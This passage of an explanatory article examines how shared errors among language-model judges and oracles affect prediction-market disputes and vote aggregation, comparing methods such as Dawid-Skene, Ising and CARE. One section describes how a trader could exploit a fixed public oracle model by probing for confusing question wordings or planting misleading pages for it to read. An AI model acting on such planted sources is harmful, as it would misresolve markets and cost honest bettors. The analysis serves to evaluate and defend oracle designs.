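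Kota also suggests letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient, since the experiment allowed only "yes" or "no". This option might have prevented the mistake about the share index, because the models had detected that their sources contained only forecasts.

### Models on disputed cases

People vote in UMA or Kleros only after somebody has objected, so the cases are likely to be harder than most of Kalshi's. Wen, Zhou and Huang tested their five models on such disputes, comparing the majority of each model's three answers with UMA's final decision.

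| Model | Agreement with UMA on 259 disputed events |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. If UMA's voters were wrong about the suit, a model that agreed with them was wrong too. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but an instruction is less reliable than a filter, so a search could still have turned up reports of the result. It would also help to know how often the first proposed answer won, because always accepting it might score well.

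UMA, however, pays voters for agreeing with its final answer. Suppose a voter always follows DeepSeek, which agrees with UMA 89.58% of the time, and 80% of the stake backs the winning answer. The voter gains about 0.012% of their stake per vote on average, while a voter who stays away loses 0.1%. Even when the vote is so lopsided that winners gain almost nothing, following the model costs only about a tenth as much as not voting. UMA's penalty for missed votes therefore gives busy holders a good reason to use a model. As more of them do, the model's agreement with the majority will rise, even if its accuracy doesn't.

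A smaller test shows how much the choice of model can matter. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer), by three people from Kleros, including its founder, Federico Ast, reports a test of two models on 99 disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Human jurors at Kleros had already decided the disputes, and the models received the same instructions and rules. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to what the human jurors had done.

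The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, reached a different verdict in 11 cases. Ten of those changes favoured the company, whose share of wins rose from 86% to 95%. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. The older version treated the company's lack of proof that the customer had authorised the payment as a strong sign of fraud, while the newer one still placed the burden of proof on the customer.

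Nobody knows which verdicts were correct, so the test can't show which version is the better judge. But if every juror used Claude, an update could change overnight which claims win, without any change in the rules. Jurors who updated late would lose money for giving the previous day's majority answer.

Ast and his colleagues recommend large panels of different models so that individual leanings average out. This should help when the models lean in different directions, but ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each ruled for the company in at least 82 of the 99 cases. If some of those rulings reflect a shared preference for the side with better paperwork, averaging across a panel would not remove it.

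None of these experiments measures how many UMA or Kleros voters use language models. UMA has a bot that uses one to answer market questions for about half a cent each. (Kota gives its accuracy as about 90% in one place and 78% in another.) UMA also encourages automation to increase participation, but an automated participant need not run a language model. In networks such as GenLayer, the computers that approve transactions, called validators, run language models by design. The experiments don't cover those networks, so how often their validators make the same mistake is still unknown. The case against a shared model therefore rests on the payment rules and on tests of models, not on a known failure of a live oracle.

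### Is a fixed model harder to corrupt?

The failures that have made the news involve people, who, unlike a model, can have money on the result. According to Schuh, one actor with about a quarter of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million Polymarket market in March 2025. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling markets is open to manipulation.

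Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* bases a proposal on this advantage. Gensyn is developing its own oracle, so it has an interest in the argument. Gensyn cites a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that found that nine accounts controlled nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, a voter also had an open bet on the question.

Gensyn would have a language model give the first answer and let token holders overturn it only by a large majority. The operators would fix the model's parameters and prompt before betting began, so that nobody could adjust them to suit a bet. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. If the model is right, an attacker needs a share α of the votes to replace the answer with a false one. If the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which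 takes a share of about 1 − α. Gensyn measures the danger as:

vulnerability = the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

The two terms are equal when α = 1 − ε, which gives the lowest possible value, ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%. If an attacker can influence the first answer, as with a human proposer, no threshold brings the worst case below 50%. (These percentages combine the chance of an error with the share of votes an attacker needs, so they aren't the probability of a successful attack.)

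This is an improvement on questions that the model gets right. A holder with 25% of the votes would fall far short of the 95% needed to overturn a correct answer. UMA's current threshold is much lower, at 65% of the stake according to UMA's documentation, though Gensyn describes it as a simple majority.

When the model is wrong, though, the high threshold makes the mistake harder to correct. Just over 5% of the votes would be enough to block a correction, so the same holder could do it alone, as could much smaller holders. With an error rate of 17%, roughly that of Kota's panel, the best threshold would be 83%, and blocking a correction would take just over 17% of the votes.

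Gensyn's calculation also assumes that all the other voters recognise a wrong answer and vote to correct it. If they check the first answer by running the same model, they will usually confirm it, and the mistake will stand even without an attacker. Under a 95% threshold, such voters can unintentionally block a correction with only 6% of the stake.

A dishonest trader can also practise attacks on a public model. Suppose the true answer is almost certainly "no", so a bet that pays a dollar if the answer is "yes" costs ten cents. A trader who discovers that the model will answer "yes" can make 90 cents on each bet without bribing anyone. The trader might look for questions whose wording confuses the model, or publish misleading pages for it to find. Kota lists planted sources as a danger that the experiment did not test, and notes that all three models would read the same ones. The trader can't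 be sure an attack will work, because the model answers only after the event, when honest reports should also be available.

Gensyn acknowledges much of this. It notes that language models' mistakes tend to follow patterns people can learn, which makes an oracle cheap to attack, and suggests auditing a model on old questions and paying people to find its biases. An audit of a few hundred questions should catch a common weakness, such as a habit of answering "no" whenever the sources don't contain the answer. But it could easily miss a rare one, and a trader could profit from a single mistake if enough money is bet on the question.

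The reply is right that a fixed model is harder to bribe than token holders who have bets of their own. Its standards also won't change between versions. But people can still exploit its mistakes, and a vote can correct them only if enough voters check the evidence themselves.

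## Choosing and weighting models by how they fail together

A majority vote gives ten copies of one model ten votes. An operator who knew which reporters tend to fail together could give their agreement less weight, or replace some of them with reporters that fail on different questions. There are several methods for doing this, and some do fairly well in tests. But most either need correct answers to start with or rely on an assumption that can't be confirmed without them.

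### Weighting votes without an answer key

Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It estimates the right answers and the reliability of each judge at the same time:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each judge with these guesses to estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use the estimates to weight the votes, and work out new guesses.
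4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

If a judge is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, its vote gets a weight of log(p/(1−p)). The weight is 2.20 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the better judge outvotes five of the weaker ones. With more than two possible ratings, each judge has a table of error rates. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality varies smoothly instead of falling into separate classes, the method still has some error however many items it learns from.

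A more serious problem for related models is that the method assumes independent errors once the true answer is fixed:

Pr(all votes | truth) = Pr(vote 1 | truth) × Pr(vote 2 | truth) × …

If four of seven judges share a misconception, they are the majority in step 1 on the questions it affects, so step 2 rates them as accurate and step 3 gives them even more weight. On MNLI, Kohli's panel of nine judges scored 70.7% with this method and 72.0% with a plain majority vote.

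### Two votes for "yes" that are evidence for "no"

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption by adding a term for every pair of judges. They borrow the Ising model from physics, where it describes how atoms in a magnet influence each other. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes "yes" and 0 when it votes "no", then for each possible truth y:

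Pr(votes | y) is proportional to exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

The first sum runs over the judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ describes how readily judge j votes "yes", and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. Both h and W can depend on the true answer. If every W is zero, the formula reduces to Dawid and Skene's for yes/no questions.

The pair terms can reverse a verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe two judges who tend to agree when the right answer is "no" and to disagree when it is "yes". This might happen if the same polished mistakes fool both judges, but each looks for a different virtue in a correct answer. With invented numbers:

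| Votes of judges B and C | If the truth is "yes" | If the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 15% | 30% |
| One of each | 80% | 10% |
| Both "no" | 5% | 60% |

Each judge votes "yes" 55% of the time when the truth is "yes" and 35% of the time when it is "no", so each is somewhat better than chance. If the judges were independent, two "yes" votes would favour "yes" by 0.55² to 0.35², or about 2.5 to 1. In fact, two "yes" votes are twice as common when the truth is "no" as when it is "yes".

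A third judge, A, is independent of the other two, is right 60% of the time, and votes "no". The majority vote is "yes". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, treating all three judges as independent gives "yes" a probability of 62%, but the true probability is 25%.

The paper's own numerical example is more extreme. Assuming independence gives 96.8%, but the true figure is 3.8%. However, two of its three judges vote "yes" more than 90% of the time when the truth is "no", and less than 30% of the time when it is "yes". Real judges rarely vote against the truth so consistently, so the example shows how much dependence can matter in principle, but not how often it matters that much.

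### What the new rules gained

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their rule with ten judges from the Claude, GPT-oss, Llama and DeepSeek families. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
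| Ising rule, same pair terms for both truths | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising rule, separate pair terms for each truth | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

The Ising rules beat the weighted vote by six to ten percentage points. The researchers fitted them to 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items and used the correct answers only to measure the result. With ten judges, the fullest version has 111 numbers to estimate, compared with 21 under independence, which helps explain why it needs so many items. The comparison leaves out the best single judge, which has beaten the whole panel in several other experiments.

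Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the causes of the dependence instead of the pairs. They assume that judges' scores reflect the quality of an answer and also some confounders, such as its length or style, that sway many judges at once. Their method starts from a table of how the judges' scores vary together, inverts it, and splits the result into two parts:

inverse covariance = S − L

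S contains a few direct links between particular judges, and L contains the influences that affect many of them. By default, the method treats the strongest of these influences as quality.

That default is the method's weak point because, if judges respond more to length than to correctness, the method will treat length as quality. A search for coherent labels can fail in a similar way, by settling on whichever feature is most salient to the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings where the default looks doubtful.

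They tested the method with 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority vote, which is an odd rule for scores. Compared with a plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%. On the other six datasets, the version designed for categories and preferences beat majority vote by 3 to 21 percentage points, while the version designed for continuous scores did worse than majority vote on three. Dawid and Skene's method also did worse than majority vote on three, by 15 points on two of them.

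Zhao and colleagues also tested the methods on fake answers that contain only a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority vote accepted 67% of these and *CARE* accepted none. But every answer in that test was wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have done as well as *CARE*.

### The 11% limit

These gains are compatible with Kohli's finding that better aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, because that figure covers only Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy. Neither uses information about which judges fail together. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between errors. They closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, or about 1.4 percentage points, but did worse than majority vote on AlphaNLI, so Kohli set them aside as unstable.

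Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of 2.2 effective ones is too strong, because the effective number describes only the plain average. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a large panel can be almost infallible even if each judge is right exactly half the time. Suppose that when the truth is "yes", nearly all the judges vote together, with equal probability of choosing "yes" or "no". When the truth is "no", they split about evenly. A lopsided vote in either direction then means "yes". The learned forecasting weights that subtract one model's forecast from another's exploit dependence in a similar way.

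The results show that 11% is not a general limit, but they don't show that an Ising rule would help Kohli's panel. The judges and tasks were different, and the theorem describes a hypothetical crowd.

### Choosing which models to ask

Another approach is to choose the panel more carefully in the first place. Turkmen and colleagues build it one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answer would reveal the most about the correct one, given the answers already in hand. If a model's errors don't depend on which answer is correct, the information it adds is:

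gain = I(model; truth) − I(model; panel) + I(model's errors; panel's errors)

Here I is mutual information, in bits. The last term rewards shared errors to offset the second term, which penalises all agreement, including agreement between two models that are both right.

Suppose a panel has one model, which answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly. A copy's answers carry 0.28 bits of information about the truth. Subtracting the 1 bit they share with the panel's answers, then adding back the 0.72 bits they share because the errors are identical, gives a gain of zero. A model with the same accuracy but independent errors shares only 0.10 bits with the panel, so adding it gains 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 bits.

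On medical exam questions, the method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash out of 12 models. Panels of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A version without the last term gave too much weight to diversity. Its second choice was a Llama model that was right only 66% of the time, and the panel's error levelled off at around 17.3%.

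The improvement is small for the effort required. In one of the runs, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong 16.9% of the time, and adding four models lowered that by roughly half a percentage point. The method also used about 6,700 labelled items. On a second test, with 13 models, the full panel was wrong 17.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 alone about 15%. The combination rule needs a probability for each of the 8,192 possible patterns of 13 votes, and it had only 8,000 labelled items to estimate them from. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses far fewer labels, roughly 100, to filter and select judges, but reports that the results of its strictest selector remain uncertain.

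The formula that Turkmen and colleagues give for the error of an unlimited crowd holds even under the best possible aggregation rule:

remaining error = Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the underlying correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with the medical models' average correlation of 0.55, this gives 12.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.45 reduces it to 10.5%. But if the more varied models are right only 77.7% of the time, the remaining error is back at 12.8%. A reduction of 0.1 in the correlation is therefore worth a little over two percentage points of accuracy here.

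### When the different model is also the weaker one

A weak member lowers accuracy more when the panel is small and votes are equal. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, all with independent errors. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the strong model does better alone. The two weaker models would each have to be right 75% of the time for the majority to match it. Weighting each model by the log odds of its accuracy would prevent the loss, since the strong model's weight of 2.20 exceeds the others' combined 1.69. But the strong model would then decide every question, so asking the other two would waste money.

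*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, by Josef Chen, measured this loss in all 455 possible trios drawn from 15 real models. On average, the majority vote scored ten percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard test and two points below on an easier one.

Diversity did help when the models were about equally good. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared mixed panels of three with three samples from the best single model. The mixed panels' errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples, and the mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average. They scored higher in all 60 splits of the data, but on mathematics problems the advantage fell to two points, which could be due to chance.

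### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote, a weighting scheme or a program that sends each question to one model can only return an answer that some model gave. If all the models are wrong on a share β of questions, then:

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

Chen points out that β can't be determined from correlations between pairs of models. Two invented trios show why. In both, each model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and each pair is wrong together on four, the number expected if their errors were independent.

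| | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that exactly one model misses | 36 | 48 |
| Questions that exactly two models miss | 12 | 0 |
| Questions that all three miss | 0 | 4 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 96% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote on yes/no questions | 88% | 96% |

The second trio has the lower ceiling, but its vote is more accurate. So β is the right measure for someone who can recognise a correct answer among several, but a poor one for someone who has to count votes.

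About 5% of the mathematics problems were missed by all 67 of Chen's models, and 7.9% of 63 hard programming problems were missed by all 18 models tested. Question format also matters a great deal. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of them. Lucky guesses had evidently inflated the number of questions the models seemed able to answer.

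These figures also suggest that Turkmen and colleagues' formula underestimates how often large groups fail together. A statistical model with the same bell shape predicts that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual 5%. Chen found no discrepancy for pairs of models, but it grew with the size of the group, which may be why the bell shape fitted the medical panel of 12 so well. Chen attributes the discrepancy to a few questions that every model gets wrong, however many take part. The evidence is thin, since all 67 failed together on only 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern.

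Reaching the ceiling is difficult in any case. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained several programs to predict which of 15 models would be right. The first scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and the more sophisticated ones did no better. When Chen had GPT-5 mini choose instead, it picked the same model for every question.

### Choosing without labels

Tieman and Markou offer a way to compare models without any correct answers. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies compress together. If C(x) is the length of reply x after compression, and xy is the two replies joined, then:

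distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two replies compress to 400 bytes each and 600 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.5. The researchers then remove the part of that distance that can be predicted from the same replies with their characters shuffled, so that length and choice of characters don't drive the result.

Models that were further apart by this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on all ten tests (average correlation −0.22, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning). Panels of five chosen for their distance gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels, but only slightly more correct ones. A panel left a question blank unless three members agreed, so many of the avoided mistakes probably became blanks. Because the comparison was with equally capable panels, someone who chose by distance alone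 could still end up with weak models.

### Different evidence, people and training

All these models learned from similar text, so the reporters may need to differ in more than the model they use. *SynthAVE* found that a new prompt adds little compared with a new model family. New evidence might add more. Suppose a search turns up misleading pages for 20% of questions and a model always believes what it reads. Three copies that share one search are then right 80% of the time. If each copy ran its own search, and the searches misled them independently, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

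Real searches overlap, so the benefit would be smaller. Kota's oracle experiment did not measure it, since all the models read the same sources. Tieman and Markou's did not either, and left tool use to future work. The closest test is by Zhao and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that score answers by fixed rules, for example for structure or readability. With eight of these added to the panel, *CARE*'s error was 15.2% below majority vote's, compared with 11% for the models alone. This is encouraging, but the researchers used labelled data to pick the eight, and the result comes from only one dataset.

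People are a more obvious source of different mistakes. Kohli's simulated human panels were worth about twice as many effective votes as the models, but Kohli leaves open whether a mixed panel would do as well. That depends on how often people and models make the same mistakes. A panel might have five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 and five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.08, all equally accurate. The ten are worth 5.2 votes if the people's errors are unrelated to the models', but 3.4 if the correlation between a person and a model is 0.2. People who look up the answer in a chatbot first would add very little.

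Developers could also train models to make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a model trained on one sample of data fails a given person with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples all fail that person with probability qᵏ. If q is 20%, three such models would all fail the person less than 1% of the time, while three models trained on the same sample may fail together 20% of the time.

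Separate samples take more data, so Cohen and colleagues also ask when rerunning the training on one sample is enough. Surprisingly, it works for very stable methods, those that produce the same model from different samples as long as the random seed stays the same. Their errors come mostly from the seed, which a new run changes. These theorems cover simple yes/no classifiers, and it is unclear whether they carry over to language models, which need enormous amounts of data.

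An operator who pays for five different models would like to know that they aren't one model under five names. Tieman and Markou's measure could raise suspicion if five reporters wrote in very similar ways, but it can't settle the question because it compares only outputs. Tieman and Markou note that it also picks up differences in prompts and sampling settings, which a dishonest reporter could presumably vary on purpose. To be certain, the operator would have to run the models itself or trust somebody who does.

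### Checks that don't depend on agreement

When answers can be checked reliably, one correct answer is enough, whether the answers come from different models or from repeated samples of one model. In Chen's programming test, the best single model solved 82.5% of the problems, but 92.1% were solved by at least one of the 18 models. A user could reach the higher figure by running all the programs against a thorough set of tests and keeping one that passed. A proof checker does the same for mathematics by verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone still has to make sure that the tests cover what the program should do, or that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

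Most questions have no such checker, and a model can only partly replace one. Yang and colleagues trained an auditor to compare solutions at the point where their reasoning diverges, instead of counting final answers. It beat majority vote by about 3.2 percentage points on average. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it found the correct answer 65% of the time on school mathematics and 82% of the time on a set of competition problems. The models were small, and the training examples had known answers. An auditor that shares the majority's misconception would probably accept the wrong answer.

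That leaves experts, whose time is expensive. A common compromise is to have a model judge every item, have experts label a random few, and use the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the average score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the frontier model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

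A simple case shows where the limit comes from. If the judge has marked a very large number of items, and its verdicts have a correlation r with the truth, then for the same precision:

labels needed with the judge = (1 − r²) · labels needed without it

Suppose the model being graded is right on 80 answers out of 100, and the judge's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The judge helps most if it rejects all 20 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. Then r² is 0.375, and 625 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,000 expert labels alone. If both accuracies are p, the judge can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of 2p, which never exceeds two. The same calculation applies to a panel's combined verdict, so adding judges helps only if it makes that verdict more accurate. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings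 were even smaller.

To find out which of two aggregation rules is better, an operator needs expert labels only for the items on which the rules disagree, since the rest can't favour either. To find mistakes the models share, the operator has to include randomly chosen items on which every model agrees. The usual practice of escalating split votes leaves these items out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies manual and model-assisted audits, but it simulates them and assumes that the checked items represent the others.

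Such an audit can be small. Kohli's judges were wrong on about 9% of their unanimous verdicts, and at that rate a random check of 50 of those verdicts would find at least one mistake 99% of the time. The audit works just as well when all the reporters are copies of one model, as do the spot checks that Gao and colleagues proposed for student graders.
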